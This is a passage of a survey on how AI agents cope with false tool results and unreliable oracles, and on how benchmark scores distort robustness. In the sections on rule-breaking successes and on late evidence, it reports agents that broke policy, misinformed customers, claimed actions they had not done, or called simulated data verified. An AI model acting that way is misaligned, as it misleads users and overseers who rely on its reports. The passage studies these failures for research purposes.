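One remedy is to control which results can change an agent's lasting beliefs. *TRIAGE-PIEVO* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search for better molecules and materials. These agents keep a list of scientific principles and revise it when an experiment gives an unexpected result. Such a result could be a discovery, or it could come from a fault in the evaluator that scores the experiments.

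The procedure measures surprise as the gap between the result and the agent's prediction, divided by the prediction's uncertainty. A large gap triggers up to three checks, which stop at the first failure.

| Check | Errors it catches | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement on the same evaluator | Random noise, failed runs | The result may guide the search |
| Measure the same candidate on a different evaluator | A fault in the first evaluator | The agent may propose a new principle |
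| Test new cases with an independent evaluator | Effects that hold only for the original cases or conditions | The result may count towards accepting the principle |

The first check can't catch persistent errors, and the second misses errors that both evaluators share. If a later test on new cases contradicts an accepted principle, the agent withdraws that principle and every principle derived from it.

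The standard is high because a false principle misdirects all later work, which is worse than the delay caused by missing a discovery. If L is the harm from a false revision and M is the harm from a missed discovery, the agent should revise only when the probability of a real discovery exceeds L / (L + M), which is 90% when L is nine times M.

In tests with planted faults, versions without the procedure accepted all the bad evidence. The full version accepted none and missed no planted discovery. The test design partly explains these perfect scores, because the planted discoveries were large enough to pass the third check reliably. On ordinary tasks, 4.8% of revisions were false. Without the third check, 34.5% were false, and this rose to 45.8% when a repeat on the same evaluator counted as independent evidence.

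In a short trial, checking helped only when the agent also searched widely. Adding the checks to the original agent lowered its average score from 64.8 to 60.6, but adding them to a version with a broader search raised that version's average from 62.7 to 66.0. The full system took 13.6% longer to run than the original agent.

The same procedure cut the acceptance of false evidence by more than 60% in three other research systems. It transfers easily because the program triggers the checks, so they don't depend on the model detecting a possible error. But the program checks only surprising results, so a false result that matches the agent's prediction goes straight into the history that guides its search.

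## What the scores measure and what distorts them

Gains from training and from checking procedures are measured as differences between scores, so they are only as meaningful as those scores. Tests with false answers use several kinds of score, and each can change for reasons unrelated to how an agent handles errors.

| Score | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final success | Share of tasks with the right result | Lucky guesses and broken rules |
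| Relative degradation | Share of the clean score lost under noise | How high the clean score was, and how much of it came from guessing |
| Recovery rate | Share of clean wins that survive noise | How many clean wins there were, and how many would have failed on a second try anyway |
| Evidence-supported success | Share of tasks with the right result and enough evidence for it | Whether the agent used that evidence |
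| Noticing | Share of noisy runs in which the agent expresses doubt | Doubts it keeps to itself, and whether it acts on the others |
| False distrust | Share of correct answers that the agent rejects | False answers that it accepts |
| Cost | Turns, tokens or time | Whether the extra work helped |

### Right without the evidence

Some agents can score well with little help from the oracle. MediQ is a medical test in which a model can question a patient before choosing among several answers. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B only the opening description and allowed no questions, it chose the right answer in 58% to 69% of cases, compared with 86% to 91% with the full information. In a noise test based on these cases, an agent that ignored every reply would keep at least two thirds of its score and look fairly robust.

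Guessing also distorts relative degradation. On questions with four options, a blind guesser scores 25%. An agent that falls from 50% to 40% under noise has lost 20% of its score, but 40% of its margin over guessing.

AMIGO, the hidden-dress game, shows how far final success and evidence-supported success can differ. The table gives Wang and Mahjoubfar's results for the galleries with the most similar dresses, where a blind guess would be right 14.5% of the time.

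| Model | Right guess | Right guess with enough evidence | No guess within 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 25.0% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Step3-VL-10B | 19.0% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.2% | 2.9% | 54.8% |
| Gemma4-12B | 7.8% | 2.7% | 55.3% |

For every model, more than half of the right guesses lacked the required evidence. Three models scored below the blind guesser, two of them because they usually made no guess. When Qwen3.5 guessed, it was right about 23% of the time, slightly more often than Step3-VL. Which of these two models ranks higher therefore depends on whether a missing guess counts as wrong.

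AMIGO calls the unsupported successes random guesses, which is probably too harsh. To check the evidence, its verification module puts each question about each dress to the tested model in three wordings. It rules out a dress only if all three replies agree with each other and contradict the oracle. The target must then be the single best overall match with the oracle's answers. A model that combined several weak hints could fail this check without having guessed at random.

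AMIGO's noise test includes only games won with enough evidence, but it then counts any correct final guess as a recovery, even one made without enough evidence. Lucky guesses could therefore account for part of the recovery rate, especially in small galleries.

### Replaying with the true answer

A recovery rate on its own can greatly exaggerate the harm a false answer does. Suppose an agent has won 100 games. The designers reverse one answer in each game and let the agent continue from there. It wins 59, so the false answer seems to have caused 41 losses.

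The designers then replay the same games from the same turns, but leave the true answer in place. The agent wins only 80, because it chooses its words partly at random and some of its original wins were lucky. The flip therefore accounts for 80 − 59 = 21 points, about half of the apparent 41-point loss. This is 26% of the 80 wins that recur without a flip.

Selecting only games the agent won can cause some of this drop. Suppose an agent plays equal numbers of easy and hard games, and wins 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Three quarters of its wins come from easy games. If it replayed those wins from the start, it would win, on average, 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of them. A replay that starts partway through keeps the agent's good early choices, so the agent should lose fewer games. In some set-ups, including PivotOPD's 420 control replays, it loses none, but designers have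 to run the control to find out.

Comparing the two replays of each game also makes the estimate more precise. If A and B are the results with the true and the false answer, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The more strongly the two results are correlated across games, the smaller the margin of error for their difference. In the example, the margin of error for the 21-point loss is about 12 points if the two results are unrelated, and about 8 points if the agent wins with the true answer in every game that it wins with the false one.

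*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, a 2025 paper on economic simulations, applies this idea to random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Using the same seed for both versions lowers the variance if their results are positively correlated, and loses no efficiency if they are uncorrelated. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of household robots, matches the task, scene, starting state and seed. In its checks, a robot's actions were not repeatable when the randomness was uncontrolled, but became repeatable when the seed was shared.

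A shared seed probably helps less with a language model in a guessing game. Once one version contains a false answer, the two conversations diverge, and the same random numbers may lead to unrelated choices. Replaying each version several times would average out luck better.

### When most alarms are false

Distrust is less useful when errors are rare. In another invented example, an agent receives 1,000 tool results, of which 5% are wrong. It catches 90% of the wrong results but distrusts 10% of the correct ones. It therefore distrusts 45 wrong results and 95 correct ones.

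| | Wrong results | Correct results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent distrusts | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Agent accepts | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the agent's 140 alarms, or 32%, are justified. The agent classifies 900 results correctly, while an agent that trusted everything would classify 950 correctly.

The suspicious agent may still be the better one, depending on what it does after it raises an alarm. If it repeats the call and gets the right result, it makes about three extra calls for each error it catches, which is worthwhile if one error ruins a task. If it discards the result or abandons the task, it disrupts 95 sound steps to stop 45 bad ones.

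*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that grade agents' work, rather than the agents themselves, on 637 pairs of runs. One run in each pair contains a planted fault and the other is clean. To account for false alarms, the score is the share of faulty runs that a grader flags minus the share of clean runs that it flags. The paper's own grader, Sauron, flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones, for a score of 95 points.

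This difference gives a score of zero to a grader that flags everything. But it doesn't depend on how common faults are, so it can't show what share of alarms are justified in practice. If half the runs in a test were faulty, about 98% of Sauron's alarms would be justified. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, that share would fall to 72% if 5% of runs were faulty and 33% if 1% were. The suspicious agent in the invented example would score 80 points, although most of its alarms are false.

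Few tests of agents measure false distrust. The mathematics tests had only 31 problems, which is too few to rule out a rate as high as the 10% in the example.

Noticing scores need the same control, because an agent that adds "this may be wrong" to every result would get a perfect score. Xu and colleagues graded written doubts only in failed noisy runs, so we can't tell from their grades whether an agent expresses doubt more often when something is actually wrong.

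### Errors by the oracle itself

A simulated oracle adds its own mistakes to the planted ones. AMIGO's oracle answers three wordings of each question and takes the majority answer. When Wang and Mahjoubfar ran the same procedure with a second vision-language model on 3,327 questions, the second model agreed with the original oracle on 90.8% of them. It answered Yes less often than the original (37.7% versus 43.2%). A human fashion expert agreed with the original oracle on 95.2% of 500 questions.

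Small error rates add up over a game. If the expert's 4.8% disagreement is the oracle's error rate, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in seven answers is

1 − 0.952⁷ ≈ 29%.

Given the audit's sampling error alone, this figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 40%. Both assumptions probably make it too high. Some disagreements are matters of opinion rather than errors, such as whether a waist counts as fitted, and errors may cluster on a few unclear photographs, in which case fewer games would contain one.

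These errors make the noise test harder to interpret. A game with one planted false answer may also contain an accidental one, and if the oracle's original answer was wrong, reversing it makes it right. Replaying the game with the true answer would help here too, because the agent would face the same unreliable oracle, and the remaining difference would show the effect of the planted flip.

The choice of oracle may also favor one model. AMIGO's oracle runs on Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the five models tested. If the oracle mistakes a seam on a dress for a belt, Qwen3-VL is likely to make the same mistake, so the false answer will match its own reading of the image, whereas another model would find a contradiction. Neither audit measures this advantage.

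AMIGO's rule checker makes mistakes as well. Human reviewers disagreed with it on 60 of 1,000 questions, and in 51 of these it had allowed a question they considered invalid. According to the published figures, it missed about 14% of all invalid questions. The rate was about 5% for Step3-VL's questions and 19% for Qwen3-VL's, but both samples were small. Some models may therefore have had more chances than others to repeat a question and expose a false answer.

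Huang and colleagues audited their game of Twenty Questions more widely. In the game, a language model answers "yes", "no" or "pass". They collected three replies to each question, and all three matched for 91.9% to 95.6% of questions, depending on the model and the list of targets. Most mismatches involved "pass" rather than a switch between yes and no. In their clinical task, likewise, 81% to 96% of inconsistencies were moves to or from "Not sure". These inconsistencies waste a question, but they don't point to a wrong candidate the way a flipped answer does.

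An oracle can also be consistently wrong. Asked whether a T-Rex is a living thing, two of three oracle models answered no, and the human annotator answered yes. Asking a second model could therefore have confirmed the error. Across 300 questions, the annotator agreed with each of the three models 91% to 96% of the time.

To find out whether such errors were causing lost games, Huang and colleagues checked their oracle, GPT-5-mini, on 1,669 turns where two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same definite yes or no. The oracle agreed with them on 99.9% of these turns. The guesser still failed in 72% of the 110 games, out of 111, that had no identifiable error, so clear mistakes by the oracle can't explain most of the failures. However, the check covers only clear-cut questions, because it excludes turns where the two reference models disagreed or gave an uncertain answer.

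Matching questions to answers was harder in the clinical task, where the oracle had to link the agent's free-text question to an item in a medical guideline. In a manual check of 200 replies, 7% were clear mismatches. In one, the agent asked about the type of hair loss, and the oracle treated the question as one about its duration. The oracle handled 91% of GPT-5's questions correctly and 85% of Qwen3-30B's. The difference could be due to chance, but an agent that words its questions poorly may well get worse answers, and a single error rate for the oracle would hide this.

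Even truthful oracles can make a task easier or harder. In some of Huang and colleagues' puzzles, several replies are consistent with the hidden answer, and the oracle can choose the most or the least helpful one. All four models they compared gathered enough information most often with the cooperative oracle, which chooses the most helpful reply. But their success fell by 25 to 42 points as the number of missing facts rose from one to four, whether the oracle was cooperative or random.

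### Successes that broke the rules

A work task can end with the right entries in the database even though the agent broke the company's policy or misinformed the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They tested three agents four times on each task. A success counted as sound only if the agent:

- followed the policy
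- described the policy correctly
- did what it claimed to have done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

| Agent and task | Counted as success | Also followed procedure | Successes that broke procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
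| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi under the ordinary scoring but lower under the stricter scoring. The stricter scoring has an even larger effect on the share of tasks that an agent completes in all four attempts, which falls from 58% to 24% for GPT-5 in retail.

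GPT-5 judged whether agents had committed violations, and it was also the best-performing agent. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 95% of them. This shows that its flags were rarely wrong, but not how many violations it missed, so a bias towards its own work could have gone undetected. The stricter score also counts every violation equally, whether an agent fails to answer a minor question or makes a forbidden booking.

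Breaking procedure could even make an agent look robust to noise. An agent that skips a required lookup never sees the false result, and one that makes up a price isn't misled by a wrong one. If the final state happens to be right, both agents count as having recovered.

The simulated customer also caused some accidental successes by confirming an action and ending the conversation in the same message, which prevented the agent from carrying it out. In EVA-Bench, a similar early ending could turn a good run into a failure.

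To detect violations, a judge has to see what the agent did as well as what it reported. Sanayei and colleagues compared graders on 2,586 criteria that people had already judged, using a score that balances missed failures against false alarms, with a maximum of 1. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, a grader that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65. Sauron, which can inspect the final state and the record of actions, scored 0.96. The comparison comes from Sauron's developers, and the graders differ in other ways, so better access may not account for the whole gap.

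### Cheap failures

An agent that gives up early can look efficient because it uses few turns. In AMIGO's largest galleries, Qwen3-VL averaged only 3.8 turns per game because most of its games ended in an early wrong guess. Its evidence-supported wins averaged 9.6 turns.

Dividing the total cost by the number of successes is more informative, and the result depends on what counts as a success. The table shows this calculation for Cao and colleagues' retail results.

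| Agent | Tokens per task | Tokens per success | Tokens per success that followed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71,000 | 90,000 | 123,000 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70,000 | 114,000 | 258,000 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 89,000 | 131,000 | 558,000 |

GPT-5 and Kimi use almost the same number of tokens per task, but Kimi uses about twice as many per sound success. Kimi also made the fewest tool calls of the three, partly because it skipped more required actions. In a noise test, few calls could likewise mean that the agent checked efficiently or that it didn't check at all.

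### What a sound test should report

Readers can correct for many of these distortions if they have the underlying records. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) distinguishes between having enough evidence to recalculate a result and having the records of all the runs. In its system, experimenters publish a signed list of planned runs before starting, so readers can tell if one is missing. In a trial with 30 simulated sales, Zhu and Chang withheld one final record, and the program reported that it could no longer confirm the set was complete. The same people controlled every part of the trial, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show whether it can resist someone determined to cheat.

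Zhu and Chang also describe an earlier experiment in which a safeguard for automated sales seemed to work. The comparison was invalid because the versions with and without the safeguard also used different offer formats. A smaller repeat with the same format for both estimated a benefit of 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. A noise test can mislead in the same way if the noisy runs are too few or also use a different prompt or turn limit.

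Publishing the calculations also matters, because readers can then check them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which proposes ways to measure reliability, credits four readers with finding a mistake in how an earlier version calculated outcome consistency.

At a minimum, a test with false answers should report:

- The type, rate and position of the noise. A rate of 10% per answer is very different from one false answer in 10% of runs. The report should also give the oracle's own error rate, measured against people or known facts.
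- Whether errors persist. Readers need to know what happens when the agent repeats a question, and which other questions or sources still give the truth.
- Paired replays. Each noisy replay needs a partner that starts at the same turn with the true answer, and the report should give both success rates as well as the difference.
- False distrust. The test should include correct answers and clean runs, and record whether the agent checked a correct answer or rejected it.
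- Sample sizes. The report should give the number of different tasks, the number of replays of each, and margins of error. Measuring the 21-point loss in the invented example to within 5 points would take about 620 games if the paired results were unrelated, and about 255 with the best possible pairing. Showing that false distrust is below 1% would take about 300 correct answers without a single rejection.

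## From one false answer to a long task

Even a test that reports all of this usually covers a short run with few false answers. A working agent may take hundreds of steps and meet many false answers, so predicting its reliability requires extrapolation.

The simplest way is to treat every step alike. Suppose a false answer arrives at each step with probability e, the agent repairs the damage with probability r, and a single unrepaired error ruins the task. The chance of success over n steps is then

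(1 − e(1 − r))^n.

The table shows the result when e is 0.05.

| Steps | r = 0.59 | r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 49% |
| 50 | 35% | 17% |
| 100 | 13% | 3% |

The values of r are only illustrations. They match AMIGO's best and worst average recovery rates, which come from short games with one flipped answer. Nobody has shown that these rates hold for each error in a long task.

The chance of completing a task depends on e and r only through the product e(1 − r), so halving the rate of false answers helps exactly as much as halving the share that go unrepaired. With e at 0.05, an agent must repair about 86% of false answers to have an even chance of completing 100 steps, and about 95% for 300 steps.

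Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model without repair. If each step succeeds with probability p, the agent can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success drops to s. An agent with 99% accuracy per step therefore has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. They conclude, optimistically, that a gain that looks tiny on a short test can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can finish. But they treat constant accuracy and the absence of self-correction as simplifications, and their experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy.

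### When a mistake is final

The model fits best where the agent can't undo a mistake. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) introduces three small games in which a program can always determine the best move. In ListWorld, the agent shortens a list by deleting items from left to right. Suppose the list is A, B, C, D, E and the target is B, D, E. After the agent deletes A, C moves from position 2 to position 1 (counting from 0). If the agent doesn't account for this shift and deletes position 2 to remove C, it removes D instead and can't put it back. In TreeWorld, the agent opens the branches of a tree until it finds a certain value, and in GridWorld it walks to a goal while avoiding holes.

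The program could give the agent three kinds of perfect help: the next subtask of an optimal plan, an accurate description of the current state, or a history cut down to what the agent still needs. Most of this help raised success, but the best kind varied. Shortening the history helped most in ListWorld but lowered success in GridWorld. In TreeWorld, where the agent has to backtrack, the description of the state helped most. Shortening the history helped the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but not those with 14 and 32 billion.

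In some settings, almost every game failed even though more than 60% of the moves were optimal. Rakhsha and colleagues conclude that an agent has to be almost perfect at every step. At 60% accuracy per step, for example, an agent gets through ten steps without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. But the gap between step accuracy and success was largest in ListWorld, probably because a wrong deletion can't be undone, whereas opening the wrong branch in TreeWorld only wastes a turn. The need for near-perfect steps therefore applies mainly to tasks with irreversible actions. The tests also used older models (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o), and the Qwen3 models ran without their thinking mode.

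### False answers that cluster or do no harm

The simple model spreads false answers evenly over all tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have sound sources and no false answers, while the other half have false answers at 10% of steps. The average is still 5%. With r at 0.59, success over 20 steps rises from 66% to 72%, a difference that a small test would miss. Over 100 steps, success rises from 13% to 51%.

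Real tool faults probably do cluster. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built a fault profile from bug reports and other discussions in 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools. In this profile, 91% of failures are permanent, so they recur on every call. The researchers acknowledge that people are more likely to report lasting faults than passing ones, so the true share may be lower.

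Some false answers also do no harm, because the agent doesn't need the information. If half are harmless, e is effectively halved, and success over 100 steps rises from 13% to 36% when r is 0.59. But applying this correction to a recovery rate like AMIGO's would count harmless flips twice, because AMIGO already counts them as recoveries.

However, repairs take time, as some very long successful runs in Xu and colleagues' study suggest, and more false answers can arrive meanwhile, which lowers the chance of success. If each false answer adds four steps on average, a 100-step task grows to 125 steps, and the chance of success falls from 13% to about 8%.

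### Evidence that arrives later

The simple model also assumes that the agent repairs an error at once or never. Suppose instead that every later step gives it another chance. A sound run goes wrong with probability a at each step, and a run that has gone wrong becomes sound again with probability c. The chance that the run is sound after many steps then levels off at

c / (a + c).

With a = 0.05 and c = 0.09, success over 20 steps is 66%, the same as in the simple model with r = 0.59. Over 100 steps it is 64%, compared with 13% in the simple model. A 20-step test would give these two agents the same score, although the first is far better suited to long tasks.

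This better result is possible only if evidence exposes the error while the agent can still fix it. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that later tool calls may contradict a planted error before it influences the agent's work, only afterwards, or never. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, marks three moments in a failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the run doesn't recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. If the sign comes after the second moment, c is already zero when the agent sees it.

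Agents also have to use the evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

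Since all 95 runs failed, they can't show how often evidence leads to a repair. They are also weaker evidence than they seem that early errors are especially dangerous. The typical recorded error occurred 18% of the way through the run, but the annotator was told to record the earliest error that contributed to the failure. If every run had three such errors at random points, the earliest would typically come about 21% of the way through.

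A sample that includes successes is more informative. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs of up to 200 steps, in which human annotators marked the agent's first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% for software engineering and 19% for computer use (here, solving tasks in a terminal). The software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake, but had less feedback to help them find and confirm a fix.

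The tasks in the two groups may also differ in difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. These rates can't replace r in the formula, because they measure outcomes at the end of the run, after any further mistakes. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, so a model of separate errors describes them poorly.

The chance of a repair may also shrink as a run gets longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers some evidence from single problems, where models started fewer self-checks when their input contained a lot of additional material. In one experiment, the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that a model had produced with a long input. This improved the answers, but it helped more when they removed the extra material first.

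### Errors in a model's own history

An uncorrected error may also cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns many common words numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives a word and adds that word's number to a running total. Almost all the tested models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

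They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of those answers wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so any fall in accuracy comes from new errors.

Larger models coped better with a long history. When the history contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost always right at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text will also continue a pattern of errors.

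Newer models that reason before answering did much better. Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept their accuracy stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, perhaps because the software had removed the old reasoning from the history. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn was less effective. The rechecking helped Gemma 3 at first but soon filled the space available for its history, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

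In a separate test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5 makes about one mistake per 9,800 additions and Claude makes about one per 1,900.

These results don't show that thinking models recover from errors. The scoring rule gives full marks to a model that correctly adds 7 to a wrong total, so the total can stay wrong to the end. The wrong answers were also the model's own, so a model that ignores them might still rely on a false tool result.

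The number of mistakes matters in ordinary conversations too. *Pigeonholing* (2026) filled a chat with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, from either the user or the model. Every model became more susceptible to them as their number grew. The models also became more confident when the chat contained earlier answers, including wrong ones.

In long work tasks, mistakes tend to cluster. In the coding runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If only the previous step mattered, 100 coding steps would contain about five wrong ones, compared with three if the error rate didn't rise after a mistake. For computer use, there would be about 11 instead of five. The increase is smaller than the jump in error rates might suggest because most bursts of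 mistakes are short, but a later correct step doesn't necessarily undo the damage. Some of the clustering may also simply reflect difficult tasks, which would have more wrong steps even if no mistake caused another.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the remaining errors are deeper and harder for the model to correct by itself. In the simple model, if the error rate per step (e) halved while the share of errors corrected (r) fell from 0.59 to 0.30, success over 100 steps would rise only from 13% to 17%.

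### Errors outside the conversation

Sinha and colleagues could remove an error by correcting the conversation, because the running total existed nowhere else. In a work task, the error may also be in a database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in this situation in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). The models took over from other agents on 319 jobs, such as a weekly meal plan. Each job was two thirds done, and the previous agent had already saved a wrong value.

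| What the new agent saw | Next entries right |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| A history altered to show that the previous agent had saved the right value | 44% |
| The original history and an empty note | 51% |
| The original history and a note identifying the error | 66% |

The altered history contained the right value but hid the need to enter it. The two edits also differ in other ways, such as who appears to be speaking, so honesty may not explain the whole difference. Every job contained an error, so the experiment can't show whether one error causes others. Most agents also used all 24 allotted steps, and some might have fixed more entries with more steps.

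A second experiment comes closer to a flipped answer. After an agent wrote to a database, Pakhomov and colleagues either kept or undid the change, and told the agent that the write had succeeded or failed.

| What had really happened | Success after a true report | Success after a false report |
|---|---|---|
| The change was missing | 45% | 28% |
| The change was in place | 49% | 38% |

One false answer in the middle of a task can still seriously hurt recent models' performance. A false report of success lowered scores by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered them by 11. One plausible reason for the difference is that an agent that believes a write failed will try again, and may then discover the truth.

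### When errors arrive, and how many

The simple model assumes that the timing of a false answer doesn't matter and that each false answer does damage independently of the others. No test published by November 2026 seems to have varied both the timing and the number of false answers in runs of hundreds of steps while holding everything else constant.

AgentNoiseBench comes closest on timing, with its finding that noise in the middle of a task usually did the most harm. Most other tests leave timing fixed or mix it up with something else:

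- *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) alters only the first tool call, for example by changing London to Manchester.
- In the mathematics tests of Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 213 of the 221 false results came on the first call. All eight runs with a later one ended with the right answer, but they involved only two problems.
- *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) aimed its faults at the middle of the run, but half of them had occurred by step 3. Timeouts and false values also tended to come earlier than missing tools, so a comparison of early and late faults would partly compare different kinds of fault.

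Other studies examine how an error affects the rest of the task. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) plants a false order record partway through a customer-service task and tracks its effect on later decisions. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) gives the agent an outdated observation and varies how many actions the agent takes before it gets a fresh one or reconsiders its plan. Repeating that comparison at different points in a long run would show whether old errors are harder to correct than new ones.

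The best remedy for an agent's own mistake seems to depend on how far into a run the mistake occurs. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tested two remedies on 312 failures by agents that operate a phone. Returning the agent to the moment before its mistake raised success by 8.8 points for early failures and 3.4 for late ones. Leaving the mistake in place but supplying one correct recovery action barely helped with early failures, but raised success by 5.9 points for late ones. The pattern also appeared among tasks of similar length. A second try seems to help less late in a run, perhaps because the long history leads the agent to the same mistake.

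The number of errors is just as hard to isolate. *ParaRecover* (2026) compares a single recent error with several errors that have spread over earlier rounds, so the number and age of the errors change together. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares repeated misleading results with one early false result followed by true ones. This comparison shows whether an agent can use later true results, but an agent given repeated misleading results may never receive any.

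In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, faults cut the average score from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. The three agent programs received an average of 8.6, 2.3 and 1.8 faults per run. The programs with the most and the fewest faults lost similar amounts, 0.9 and 0.8 points more than the program with 2.3. A single permanent fault may therefore cause most of the loss. But the researchers didn't set the number of faults, and an agent that keeps calling a broken tool receives more of them.

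### More chances or more damage

The evidence is consistent with length either helping or hurting an agent that has received a false answer. A longer task gives the agent more opportunities to discover that the answer is false, but more of its work could also come to depend on that answer.

A direct test would use paired replays of tasks about 100 steps long and plant a random number of false answers at step 10, 50 or 90. The two readings predict different results for this test.

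| Measurement | If length helps | If length hurts |
|---|---|---|
| One early false answer, compared with a late one | The early one costs less | The early one costs more |
| Chance of repair at each step as the error ages | Stays level or rises | Falls |
| Success on longer and longer tasks | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Varying the number of false answers can also show whether their effects are independent. Suppose an agent given one false answer succeeds 80% as often as it does when all the answers are true. If the effects are independent, an agent given four should succeed 0.8⁴, or 41%, as often. A lower figure would mean that the errors make each other worse. A higher one could mean that the agent becomes more careful after the first error, or that it fixes several at once when it finds their common source.

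The designers would have to control when the agent first uses each false answer. If the agent gets a false answer at step 10 but doesn't use it until step 80, it has 70 steps to find the truth. If it uses the answer at step 11, the error can corrupt almost the whole job. If the designers varied when the false answers arrive without controlling when the agent first uses them, they might measure how much work depends on each answer instead of how well the agent recovers.

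Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that both readings can be right for different kinds of work. Where tests keep exposing mistakes, as in software engineering, extra steps may give the agent more chances to recover. Where the agent gets little feedback or takes irreversible actions, extra steps may only add to the damage. An agent could show both patterns in the same job if it can easily recover from a wrong price only before it sends the payment.
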